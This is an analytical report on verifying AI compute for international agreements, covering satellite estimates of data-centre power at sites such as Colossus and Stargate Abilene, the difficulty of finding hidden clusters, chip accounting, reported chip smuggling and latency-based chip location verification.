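The pictures could not show whether xAI was breaking the law. The Federation of American Scientists writes that xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, and that 35 was a clear violation. Other accounts suggest that there was no permit to violate at the time. Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* reported in August 2024 that the turbines had no air permit, citing the county health department. County officials maintained that the turbines did not need one, although federal environmental policy had long been that they did, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. A letter from the congressman Frank Pallone to Elon Musk dates the county's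 construction permit to 2 July 2025 (Pallone (2026)). IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports that xAI removed 20 turbines and obtained permits for the other 15.

xAI did not respond to Bisnow's questions about the Memphis turbines, but it has since answered a similar complaint in court. In April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP sued it over at least 27 turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, which power its newer Colossus 2 data centre. xAI argued that the turbines were mobile and therefore exempt. The state regulator had written in 2025 that it understood each turbine would stay on a flatbed trailer. On 30 October 2026 a federal judge ruled that they were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's rules and let the case continue, as The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* reports. She has not yet decided whether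 xAI broke the law, and her reading of Mississippi's rules does not settle what Tennessee required in 2024. A photograph could have confirmed that the turbines were on trailers, but not whether a turbine on a trailer needs a permit.

In August 2026 the company said it would replace its unpermitted turbines with a larger, permitted power plant, which could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

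A satellite picture of the original Colossus site from 19 October 2025 shows 12 turbines, three fewer than the permit allows. The Federation of American Scientists takes this as a sign that xAI is complying, but the picture supports that only for the number of turbines on that day. The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group that welcomed the permit, described the 15 permitted turbines as a secondary emergency backup. The picture can't be used to test that claim because it doesn't show whether the turbines were on. A series of thermal pictures could be, since emergency generators should be cold most of the time.

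Analysts could also check an estimate of Colossus's grid power. In July 2024 the local utility published an annotated satellite picture that gave 8 MW for an existing substation and 150 MW for a planned one. A third substation later appeared that was about as large as the second, so the Federation inferred that it too would supply about 150 MW. In May 2025 the utility announced that the second was providing 142 MW and that another 150 MW was on its way, for a total of 300 MW. The inference was about right, but it depended on the utility's figure for a substation of similar size.

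Estimates based on cooling were much less precise. According to the Federation, Epoch AI's estimates for the site ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, which is consistent with 300 MW but equally consistent with 250 or 450 MW.

### Stargate Abilene

The Abilene campus has eight buildings. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI had six figures for each building's total power, some from direct reports and others from its own cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the analysts judged 147 MW the most trustworthy. The highest figure is 37% above the lowest, which is a good result for this kind of work, but across the campus the difference comes to about 400 MW, nearly the power of three buildings.

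The chosen figure agrees well with Crusoe's, since 103 MW of IT power multiplied by the usual peak PUE of 1.4 gives 144 MW. On 10 September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, had been handed over to the customer, which is exactly 103 MW each. But Crusoe and Oracle are partners in the project and may both have taken the number from the same design, so their agreement is weaker support than an independent measurement would be. The images provide evidence that the buildings exist and have cooling equipment, which the companies' figures cannot.

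Working out when each building began operating took both pictures and written sources. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* counts Building 1 as fully operational from 26 September 2025. A picture from that day shows it finished, with many cars neatly parked, while trucks and construction equipment were still around Building 2. Crusoe announced a few days later that the first phase was live. For Building 2, the analysts used the completion date of 24 December from a state filing and checked that a picture from 15 January was consistent with it.

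The outside of a building can be finished well before the inside is. On 24 March 2026, Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene looked complete, although there were fewer cars beside them than beside the first two. On 22 April, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational at the site, about the IT power of two buildings. Counting all four buildings that looked finished would have given 412 MW, about twice Oracle's figure. Oracle had no obvious reason to understate its progress, so its lower number is more believable than a higher one would have been. Epoch AI now estimates that Buildings 3 and 4 started up around 23 May.

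The same caution applies to the site's latest total of 824 MW and just over a million H100-equivalents. A quarter of that total comes from Buildings 7 and 8, which the analysts assume began running by 1 November 2026. They based this on how long Building 3 took to start up after reaching a similar stage. When Oracle reported on the first six buildings in September, it gave no date for the last two.

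### Horinger

The Inner Mongolian campus with the smeared fans belongs to Huawei and is at Horinger, near Hohhot. In a report on the campus that the institute published on 6 November 2026, Ben Cottier estimated that it had 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*).

The images first helped establish which buildings to count. The campus has three zones, and the estimate includes only the two with the dense cooling that AI chips need.

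Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* describes how the analysts estimated a power capacity of 286 MW by counting and measuring the cooling equipment on four buildings, three of them already running. They compared this with the site's substation, which can supply 304 MW, and its backup generators, which can supply 230 MW. The substation figure fits the estimate well because a site needs a supply at least as large as its load. The generators' capacity is about 20% below the estimate, but this is weak evidence against it because the largest AI sites increasingly have less backup power than their peak load.

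The site's page gives only 216 MW of IT power for the same four buildings, probably because of an adjustment for empty racks. Local reports put rack occupancy in the surrounding development zone at about 76%, and the analysts multiply each building's capacity by that rate, which would reduce 286 MW to 217 MW. The rate is an average for the whole zone, so Huawei's own buildings may be fuller or emptier.

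The result for the three operating buildings is 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents. According to Xataka, the analysts assume that the H100-equivalents come from about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. They based this mix on Huawei's chip sales and the usual delay between sale and installation. Each 910C counts as about 76% of an H100, so the 910Cs account for nearly all of the total.

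Provided that the analysts are right about the chips, Horinger would be much smaller than Colossus 2 even if the estimate of 81,000 H100-equivalents were considerably too low. If every rack were full, Horinger would have about 107,000. If the power estimate were also too low by a factor of 1.4, it would have about 149,000, which is still only 13% of Colossus 2.

Claims about the future of the campus are much harder to judge, because the buildings they describe have no cooling equipment to count yet. A sixth building, under construction in August 2026, can reportedly hold 100,000 of Huawei's next-generation chips. Another report, which is unconfirmed, suggests the campus could grow to 50 buildings.

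### The doubts of Heim and Pilz

In late 2024, before Epoch AI launched its database, Heim and Pilz argued that satellite pictures reveal too little about the number and type of chips at a site, or their power use. The Federation of American Scientists concedes the point about chips and considers pictures better for following construction than for monitoring a finished site.

The Federation defends the use of pictures on the grounds that outsiders still need an independent check on what companies announce. Ajman and the Memphis turbines support this argument, because in both cases the pictures contradicted a public statement without anyone needing to know anything about chips.

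Heim and Pilz now look somewhat too pessimistic about power. The Omaha estimate came within 1% of the figure in the permit, and accuracy to within a factor of 1.4 is enough to distinguish a 100 MW site from a 300 MW one. But these estimates are of the power a site could use. Its actual consumption at any moment is still hard to tell from a satellite image, which can show that a fan is turning but not how fast.

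Much of the accuracy also comes from documents. At Abilene the analysts had an air permit application, state filings and frequent statements from the companies involved. Where authorities don't publish permits, or the owner wants to mislead, analysts would have to rely more heavily on the cooling model. The doubts of 2024 therefore carry more weight for a secret or hostile site than the results from Texas and Nebraska suggest.

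### What stays hidden at a well-studied site

Heim and Pilz's point about chip type has held up best. The table compares four sites, based on the chips analysts believe each contains. The figures for the two added Chinese sites come from Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* and *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*.

| Site | IT power | Chips assumed | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Zhangbei | 169 MW | Nvidia H20 | 32,000 | about 190 |
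| Huawei, Horinger | 170 MW | Ascend 910C and 910B | 81,000 | about 480 |
| VNET, Ulanqab | 221 MW | Ascend 910C | 123,000 | about 560 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,019,000 | about 1,240 |

Zhangbei and Horinger have almost the same power, but Horinger has two and a half times the computing capacity. The H20 is a chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules. If Zhangbei held the chips that Abilene has instead of H20s, its 169 MW would support about 209,000 H100-equivalents, more than six times the published estimate. There is no evidence that it does, but the cooling equipment outside could look much the same in either case.

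This is a serious problem for export controls. The analysts infer a site's chips partly from its owner's known purchases, so their estimate would leave out any chips the owner obtained secretly. Using that estimate as evidence that the site has no smuggled chips would therefore be circular.

Satellite images are no better for identifying the tenant. A cloud company may own the chips and rent them to an AI developer under a contract that neither publishes. Epoch AI says only that the chips at Ulanqab are "possibly owned and used by ByteDance", the Chinese company behind TikTok. Tenants can also change without any building work that would show up in satellite images. Trivium China (2026) mentioned in May that Anthropic, a rival of xAI, had recently leased the whole of Colossus 1.

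The workload, meaning what the chips are computing, is even harder to check. Epoch AI's *Data centers* defines an AI data centre as one that may be used to experiment on, train or deploy models, and whose buildings "may or may not be networked together". Networking matters because a training cluster has to work on one model as a unit. Two buildings with identical fans could be used together to train a new model or separately to answer questions from the public.

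Thermal imaging doesn't resolve this either. SatVu illustrates its service for data-centre investors with a thermal image of a site in Rockdale, Texas, that shows which substation units are active. The site is a bitcoin mine, and its machines turn electricity into heat just as AI chips do. A continuous record of a site's power use might distinguish training from other work, but it would have to come from a meter or another sensor near the site.

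## Searching for AI clusters that nobody has declared

To estimate the power of the Abilene campus, analysts needed pictures of only one site in Texas. To find an undeclared cluster, they would have to search everywhere one could be and rule out all the ordinary buildings. Mistakes are also harder to notice, because a later permit or company statement may correct a bad estimate for a known site, but nothing would reveal that a search had missed the right building.

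Public researchers mostly start from a tip. Epoch AI learns of data centres from company announcements, news reports, other databases, social media posts and its own earlier list of GPU clusters, and then looks for images of them. For example, its analysts learned from the New York Times that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, and then read that some were in Madison County. They searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings there because they resembled those at an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana.

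That search worked because it covered a single county and because Amazon builds to a standard pattern. Analysts would probably have neither advantage against an owner with something to hide. They do occasionally find sites by chance. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, the analysts came across Amazon and Microsoft sites that were new to them. Pictures can therefore reveal a site that no document had mentioned, although these sites were close to one the analysts were already studying.

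### What the public database leaves out

When Epoch AI's database opened in November 2025, it covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15% of all those delivered worldwide (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the AI computing capacity in operation, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because nobody knows the world total, so Epoch AI estimates it from chip sales.

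Most of the other 54% is probably not secret. The analysts prioritise the largest sites, and they say the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. They also leave out most sites that began operating before 2024, and their coverage outside the United States is still growing.

Ownership figures support this reading. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Assuming that share has not changed, a quarter of the world's capacity would be at sites they own that are missing from the database, even if every site in the database belonged to one of the five. All five companies publish accounts and apply for building permits.

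A building's absence from the database is therefore weak evidence that someone is hiding it. A secret site would almost certainly be missing, but so is about 54% of all capacity, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.9. The ratio is closer to 1 for a small site, because the analysts leave out most small sites.

### How the signatures fade with size

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how small a cluster must be before the usual detection methods fail. They work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, and are interested in international agreements that would limit AI development. They assume each H100-equivalent draws about a kilowatt. The table follows their analysis, except for the upper power figure for the largest cluster size, which comes from a study of underwater data centres.

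| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from above | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 200 MW | Long rows of chillers or cooling towers | Other large data centres, some bitcoin mines |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers beside a building of about 2,000 square metres | Few buildings of that size |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or a concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
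| 100 | About 100 kW | A few ordinary air-conditioning units | A large share of all commercial buildings |

Clusters become harder to identify by their cooling equipment as they shrink from 10,000 to 1,000 H100-equivalents. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, and they usually serve big buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a building of 2,000 square metres is therefore unusual enough to justify a closer look. A 1 MW cluster would normally use air-cooled chillers, which are common on commercial buildings. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12 m shipping container and can use the kind of cooling unit found at 43% of American commercial buildings.

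The 3% figure covers both small rooftop towers and large ones on the ground, so the large ones must be rarer, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not say by how much. If one small building in a thousand had large towers, a country with a million small buildings would still have a thousand to check.

These sizes also depend on the chips. A 10 MW building would hold about 12,400 H100-equivalents if it had Abilene's chips, but only 1,900 if it had the chips that Epoch AI assumes for Alibaba's site in Zhangbei. If satellites can find buildings only above a certain power, each new generation of chips lets a building below that limit hold more computing capacity.

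**Clymer's classifier.** The 10 MW limit comes mainly from a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to find data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Because the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, the results don't show whether the program would find a site of 5 or 8 MW.

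Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many larger sites were in the sample, so the perfect score is hard to interpret. With ten sites, a program that misses one in four would still have about a 6% chance of finding them all. With a hundred, a perfect score would be strong evidence that the program misses no more than about 3% of larger sites.

They don't give a false-positive rate either (the share of other buildings that the program wrongly flags), so we can't tell how many false leads it would produce across a whole country. The location of every data centre in the sample was already known, so probably few of the owners were trying to hide them.

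The two authors caution that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis. They think it shows that sites of that size can be detected, but doesn't rule out detecting smaller ones. More effort might find those, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods.

A utility's records can reveal a building that, like a data centre but unlike most shops and offices, draws the same power day and night. But bitcoin mines, paper mills and chip factories also have steady loads. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW. A steady load of 10 MW is noticeable, but it is weak evidence that the building runs AI. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres of that size, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 100 kW. A searcher also needs the utility's co-operation, and a site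 that generates its own electricity won't appear in the utility's records.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for buildings that stay at almost the same temperature all day because their chips run constantly. According to the report, AI data centres probably can't be distinguished from other data centres in ordinary satellite pictures, and may also be hard to tell apart from other industrial buildings.

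Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites and can photograph a building from the side, but they capture only its exterior, and a state can close its airspace. Intercepted communications are of limited help because the heavy traffic between chips during training stays on the cluster's internal network. Seismic and acoustic sensors can pick up vibration from compressors and fans, even underground, but someone has to place them nearby, so they are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

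A steady power load could draw attention to a building that looks ordinary in a picture. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining methods for this reason. Doing so helps less with small sites, because both the power and visual signals weaken as the cluster shrinks.

### Accounting for chips

An analyst can also search by counting chips. Only a few companies design AI chips, so the analyst can estimate how many exist and subtract those with known owners to estimate how many are unaccounted for.

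Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database that divides the world's AI chips among major companies and groups of customers. Of 20.2 million chips, it assigns 15.7 million to named companies and 1.12 million to Chinese owners as a group. The other 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they are probably H100-equivalents, the unit Epoch AI uses to measure each owner's share.

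That leaves about 4.5 million without a named owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think closer investigation could trace much of this and reduce the number to "on the order of a million". They treat that as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

The limit is very loose, since a million H100-equivalents is about the capacity of the whole Abilene campus. It also depends on a judgement, unsupported by any calculation, about how many more chips an investigation could trace.

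Even the 15.7 million were "traced" only by estimating each owner's share, not by following chips to buildings. Epoch AI relies on company statements, financial analysts' estimates and capital spending. Nvidia has said that its five largest cloud customers provide slightly more than half of its data-centre revenue, and analysts have estimated each customer's share. Epoch AI raised the analysts' estimate for Meta from about 11% to 13% because Meta's capital spending had grown too fast to fit the lower figure. These adjustments are sensible, but a 5% error in the 15.7 million would be 785,000 units, nearly eight times the size of a 100,000-unit cluster.

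Epoch AI works out its figure for xAI from the capacity of the company's known data centres, so the figure could not reveal chips that xAI kept elsewhere.

More seriously, the limit covers only chips whose owner is unknown. Epoch AI says its database tracks who owns chips, not who uses them, and that in early 2026 it did not cover where chips were located. A named company could have an undeclared building, perhaps at its government's request. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be 0.6% of the total assigned to named companies, so nobody could tell from these accounts that it was missing from the companies' known sites.

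The totals can also include chips that are not in use or not where the records suggest. Vendors book revenue when they deliver to a server maker, which can be months before the chips start running, so some chips that seem to be missing may be in a warehouse. Epoch AI's estimate for China leaves out smuggled chips. If Nvidia sold those chips to a buyer in another country, they are presumably counted in that buyer's total or under unknown owners.

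Chip accounting would be much more useful if the parties to an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible because a few companies dominate the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. With full tracking, inspectors would need to search only for chips made before the agreement began, of which there are already many millions.

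### The heat from a buried cluster

A cluster inside a mountain could leave the entrances, rock heaps and power lines of any other underground site. It would also have to get rid of far more heat than most of them. The flow of air or water needed to carry the heat away is:

flow = heat ÷ (heat capacity per cubic metre × temperature rise)

Warming a cubic metre of air by one degree takes about 1,200 joules, and warming a cubic metre of water takes about 4.18 million. For a 100 MW cluster and a rise of 10°C:

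air: 100,000,000 ÷ (1,200 × 10) = about 8,300 cubic metres a second

water: 100,000,000 ÷ (4,180,000 × 10) = about 2.4 cubic metres a second

At 10 metres a second, the air would need about 830 square metres of exhaust openings and the same area of intakes. Each area equals that of 17 tunnel entrances at Pickaxe Mountain combined. A small centrifuge plant drawing 29 kilowatts would need only 2.4 cubic metres of air a second, which an ordinary ventilation fan could supply.

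Cooling with water is more practical, but the site needs a source of water and somewhere to discharge it. A flow of 2.4 cubic metres a second is four times what would have been needed by the reactor at Dair Alzour, whose river pipes helped to identify it. Cooling towers would use much less water, but they have to stand in the open air and give off vapour.

A buried 100 MW cluster would therefore be much easier to notice than a buried enrichment plant. But its heat would not show that it was a cluster, because any machinery that draws 100 MW gives off the same heat. Smaller clusters would also be harder to notice, because the flow of air or water needed for cooling shrinks in proportion to the power. A 1 MW cluster needs 83 cubic metres of air or 24 litres of water a second, and many industrial sites could account for that.

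### What a small cluster could train

How much a missed cluster matters depends partly on how long it would take to train a model. The time in seconds is:

time = operations ÷ (H100-equivalents × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' maximum speed that a training run achieves, and 40% is a reasonable assumption. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that xAI trained its Grok 4 model with about 5 × 10²⁶ operations on about 100,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would need 73 days:

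5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 6.3 million seconds

A cluster of 10,000 chips would need two years to train the model, which gives satellites, informants or auditors more chances to find the site before the model is ready.

Some proposed agreements would forbid much smaller training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with limits between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. The table shows how long clusters of each size would take to reach three of these limits, and to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's.

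| H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.5 hours | 35 hours | 73 days | 146 days |
| 10,000 | 35 hours | 15 days | 2 years | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 15 days | 146 days | 20 years | 40 years |
| 100 | 146 days | 4 years | 200 years | 400 years |

Any cluster that could exceed a training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year is large enough to leave a clear signature. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a cluster with cooling equipment like a hotel's could exceed in 15 days. It would also require monitoring of clusters above the equivalent of 16 H100s, a threshold too low for any satellite search to enforce.

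A two-year training run could be valuable to a developer if an agreement is holding everyone else back, since a model that needed 5 × 10²⁶ operations could then be the strongest in the world. In an open race, the run might not be worth much. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used for leading models grows about fivefold a year, so competitors would be using about 25 times as much by the time the run finished. Better algorithms reduce the computation a developer needs for the same capability, and therefore the size of cluster that searchers have to be able to find.

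A developer could in principle connect several small clusters to shorten a training run, although slower links between sites would reduce training speed somewhat. But each extra site would give searchers another chance to detect the developer. If they had a 30% chance of finding each of ten sites, and the chances were independent, they would have a 97% chance of finding at least one. With a 5% chance for each site, they would have a 40% chance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still work when a developer spreads its chips over small clusters, because neither depends on what a building looks like.

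### Under the sea

Several companies have put computers in sealed containers on the seabed, where cold water cools them. Microsoft's Project Natick kept 864 servers off the Orkney Islands from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander sells computing from containers off Hainan. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents this way from an agreement's inspectors.

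They estimate that such a cluster would draw 150 to 200 MW and occupy 75 to 100 containers of 2 MW each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. Natick's container drew 0.24 MW, and nobody has independently verified a fully submerged container as powerful as 2 MW. Submarine cables already carry much more electricity than the cluster would need, and the sea would cool it.

Maintenance is the main obstacle. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If the rate rises in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Software can handle some of these, but technicians often have to unplug a connector, clean a fibre or replace a part by hand. A wealthy state could probably compensate with a lot of spare equipment, but this would be expensive and take a lot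 of time.

Once the cluster was running, remote sensors would have trouble finding it:

- **Thermal satellites** could probably detect the warmed water only in shallow or calm places. In still water the authors calculate a rise of about 0.7°C at the surface, or more in summer. In most open coastal water the change would be smaller than the sea's natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C.
- **Underwater microphones** could pick up the hum of the transformers, but probably only within 5 to 20 km, which usually means inside the state's own territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies.
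- **Optical and radar satellites** cannot see containers 30 m down.

HotSat-2 takes sharper thermal images, but they do not solve the first problem because its sensor covers the wrong part of the infrared for measuring absolute sea temperature. Sonar could image the containers clearly, but the survey vehicle would have to pass close to them, and the authors think an agreement would need to expressly permit such surveys.

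Construction would be far more visible. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables that a cluster would need. These ships normally broadcast their positions. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which suggests that few yards could make the containers. Satellites can watch those yards. But someone has to be watching when the work takes place, and a cable laid before the agreement, or one that looked like ordinary commercial work, would not stand out. The repair ships might still reveal the cluster later.

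Teague and colleagues conclude that a secret cluster is much less likely to be on the seabed than underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building. On land, technicians can reach the equipment and deliveries are unremarkable. They think both kinds of land site may be easier to detect than an underwater one once running, but harder to notice during construction. They studied the underwater case in detail and the other two only briefly, so their ranking of likely locations is a judgement, not a comparison of similarly detailed estimates. The ranking seems sound for a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, given how much maintenance that many chips need.

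### Whether a large site could stay secret

Epoch AI considers the secret Manhattan Project a poor comparison for AI development because a project of this size is now much harder to hide. About 3,000 people were working on the Abilene site in July 2025, and vetting them all is difficult because they came from several organisations. Anyone can also buy pictures of the cooling equipment.

The number of workers is the weaker part of this argument. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people and the American public still did not know what it was for, although Soviet spies did. Satellites matter more, since nobody could photograph the plants from orbit in 1944.

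Epoch AI is writing about gigawatt sites, which hold a million or more H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten consider smaller sites, and conclude that nobody can rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner is trying to conceal them. If the construction workforce shrinks in proportion to capacity, a site with 100,000 would need about 300 builders and one with 10,000 about 30. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that a site with 100,000 would be difficult to conceal, and Epoch AI concedes that some data centres will be too obscure for it to find.

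They conclude only that nobody can rule out a hidden site, and they give no probability that one exists. They describe active concealment as under-investigated. At most, the public evidence supports the claims that a gigawatt site would be very hard to keep secret, that a hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be a serious risk for its owner, and that a determined state might well keep a site of 10,000 hidden for some time.

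People may be the best source for sites of that size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that a data centre involves researchers, operators, cooling technicians and hardware sellers, whom inspectors could interview. It also predicts that whistleblowers would come forward, because states would probably sign such an agreement only if many people were worried about AI. This argument is weaker for a country that punishes leaks severely, and a smaller site has fewer people who could talk. Still, one tip may be enough. Outsiders found Fordow's tunnels after governments had said roughly where to look.

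Suppliers' records could provide similar leads. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, so inspectors could ask manufacturers where they sent these parts and visit any address that is not a declared site.

The same report proposes that inspectors compare each declared data centre with its plans to check for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. A search of undeclared land would miss a cluster in such a room, and an estimate based on the cooling equipment would also miss it if the cluster was small enough. A hidden group of 100,000 H100-equivalents would add about a tenth to Abilene's computing capacity, an increase well within the usual error of Epoch AI's power estimates.

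## Confirming where the chips are and what they are doing

An owner could use a hidden room to keep more chips in a building than it had declared. It could also keep fewer by removing chips after they had been counted. The building would look almost the same from above, although its fans might stop turning.

### Reports of emptied data centres

In December 2025 the technology news site The Information, citing six unnamed people, reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was training its next model on thousands of smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, which US rules ban from China. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*, the chips first went legally to data centres in Southeast Asia, where Nvidia or its partners installed and tested them. Dealers then took the servers apart, moved them through customs under false pretences and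 rebuilt them in China. The South Korean broadcaster KBS World adds that staff from Nvidia and the server makers Dell and Supermicro inspected the equipment before it left.

If this is right, the inspectors saw real chips in a real data centre, and their reports were accurate at the time. But they seem to have had no equivalent of a nuclear inspector's seal to show whether the chips stayed there.

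Nvidia replied that it had received no evidence or reports of such "phantom data centers". It called the idea far-fetched but promised to look into any tip. This denial is weak evidence either way, because the scheme was supposedly designed so that Nvidia's own staff would see nothing wrong. The accusation is not well supported either. The Decoder and KBS World both relay the same report, so they add no evidence beyond its six sources, and neither names a building that an outsider could check.

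The dealers reportedly preferred servers with eight chips each because they are easier to move. A thousand chips would fill 125 servers. At roughly 140 kg each, the servers would weigh 17.5 tonnes, which one large lorry can carry. A satellite would probably miss the loading, as it would at Isfahan. An analyst would be more likely to notice the empty hall, because its chillers would have very little heat to remove, but would need repeated thermal images of that building.

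In November 2026, loan documents provided better evidence that banned chips reach China. According to *Nvidia Blackwell Tech Used At China Site Tied To Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by NDTV Profit, a company at a Shanghai data centre had offered Nvidia hardware as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). Bloomberg entered a serial number from the filings into a public warranty database and got the model name of a rack with 72 Blackwell chips. A second company had described another Blackwell server at the same site when it borrowed money in late 2025.

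A serial number on a loan filing is weaker evidence than a sighting, but this one matched a real product, and a borrower takes a serious risk by pledging equipment it doesn't have. Such racks can weigh more than 1,500 kg, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had once said they were too big to smuggle. Bloomberg could not establish how this rack had entered China, so the documents support the claim that smuggling happens but not the story about emptied data centres.

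### Locating a chip by how fast it replies

Inspectors would not have to keep going back if each chip could prove roughly where it was. Brass and Aarne proposed a way to do this in 2024, in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It works as follows:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
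2. The chip signs the number with a secret cryptographic key and returns it.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from a holder of that chip's key.
4. The landmark works out the greatest distance the signal could have covered in the time.

Because the number is random, the chip can't prepare its reply in advance. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so:

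greatest distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × 200 km per millisecond

Light in fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 10 ÷ 2 × 200 = 1,000 km away. The owner can delay a reply but cannot speed up light in the fibre, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is near. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, since the network may have been busy.

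Radio waves travel faster than signals in fibre, covering about 300 km in a millisecond, so a checker who worries that an owner might use a radio link can put 300 in the formula. No signal can travel faster, but the chip behind the 10-millisecond reply could then be up to 1,500 km away. Brass and Aarne tried this stricter limit with real network timings and expect that honest owners would often be unable to prove their chips were nearby, perhaps more than half the time.

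The table applies both limits to three pairs of places. The first two distances come from IAPS.

| Landmark | Place to rule out | Distance | Slowest reply that rules it out, fibre | Slowest reply, any signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gdansk, Poland | Kaliningrad, Russia | about 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |
| Seoul, South Korea | Qingdao, China | about 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
| Singapore | Hainan, China | almost 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |

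Showing that a chip in Singapore isn't in China should be easy, but showing that a chip in Gdansk isn't in Kaliningrad would require an exceptionally direct connection, because the time the chip takes to sign the number adds to the measured response time.

**Why the result is a region.** Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. In an example from IAPS, a packet sent from Moscow to New York, about 7,500 km away, might travel 11,050 km through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. The round trip would take at least 110 milliseconds, which would show only that the sender was within 11,050 km of the landmark.

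Several landmarks can narrow the region. Suppose two landmarks are 1,400 km apart, and reply times show that a chip is within 1,000 km of one and 600 km of the other. The chip must be where the two circles overlap, an area 200 km across at its widest and about 740 km long. That could be enough to identify the country, but the area could contain hundreds of data centres. To distinguish two buildings 1 km apart, a landmark would have to detect a difference of a hundredth of a millisecond in reply times, which ordinary network traffic causes to vary by much more.

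Some methods achieve a median error below 10 km where there are many well-placed landmarks. They use normal network delays to estimate the chip's likely distance from landmarks, instead of its greatest possible distance. This weakens protection against cheating, because an owner with an unusually fast private line can make a chip seem closer than it is. Brass and Aarne estimate that delay methods in general are precise to within about 10 to 1,000 km.

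GPS is accurate to about 3 m in good conditions, but its signals are weak indoors, and researchers have built a device for about $200 that fakes them. Brass and Aarne therefore don't recommend relying on GPS for chips whose owners have a reason to lie.

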